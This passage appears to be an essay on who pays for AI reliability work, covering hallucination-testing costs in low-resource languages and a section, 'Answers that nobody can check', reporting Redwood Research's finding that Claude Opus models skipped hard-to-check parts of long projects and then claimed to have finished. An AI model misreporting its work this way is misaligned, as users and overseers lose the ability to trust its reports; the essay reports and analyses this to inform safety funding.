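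Testing for hallucinations costs more per customer in languages with few paying customers. If a good test costs $200,000 in any language, that is 4 cents per customer in a language with 5 million paying customers and $20 in one with 10,000. Models are also less accurate in some of these languages. On OpenAI's translated version of a general knowledge exam, its o1 model scored about 92% in English and 75% in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers but relatively little text online.

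It is less clear whether models also invent more in such languages. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš examined 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) and, after adjusting for answer length, found no correlation between how much a language appears online and how often models hallucinate in it. But they had human-labelled data for only five widely used languages and relied on machine-made data for the rest, so the finding is weakest for the languages that most need testing. Charities have paid for some of the basic materials. For example, Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation helped set up the Lacuna Fund, which has supported datasets in African languages. A development charity might have a strong reason to fund this work, though a donor who cares mainly about catastrophic risk would have little.

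### Answers that nobody can check

Customers also can't pay for honesty where they can't tell when it's missing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes long, difficult projects given to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often skipped parts of a project, most likely the parts that were hard to check, and then reported that they had finished. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted that they hadn't.

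Redwood Research estimates a roughly 70% chance that this problem will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, because it annoys paying customers. Redwood expects the problem to persist on tasks where experts disagree about what a good answer looks like. For instance, a company might collect better training data for its own engineering work, which would improve that work but barely change AI safety research. A general method that made good habits carry over to every kind of task would help far more, unless the model was deliberately deceiving its developers.

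This evidence comes mostly from one researcher's experience with unusually demanding projects, and some of his acquaintances found OpenAI's Codex less prone to overselling its work. But it fits companies' incentives, because a programmer whose code fails will complain, while a safety researcher with a plausible but worthless plan may not find out for years.

Redwood Research is a non-profit, so donors already pay for some of this work. Companies pay for some too, as OpenAI did with confessions. Redwood advises safety researchers to concentrate on the tasks that are hardest to check and warns that fixing ordinary faults mostly makes AI companies more successful. It also thinks that pressing companies to move effort from capabilities to these problems may achieve more than doing the work for them. Either way, someone will have to build tests for open-ended questions on which experts disagree.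 Such tests are hard to build, and a law firm choosing a research assistant has no reason to pay for them.
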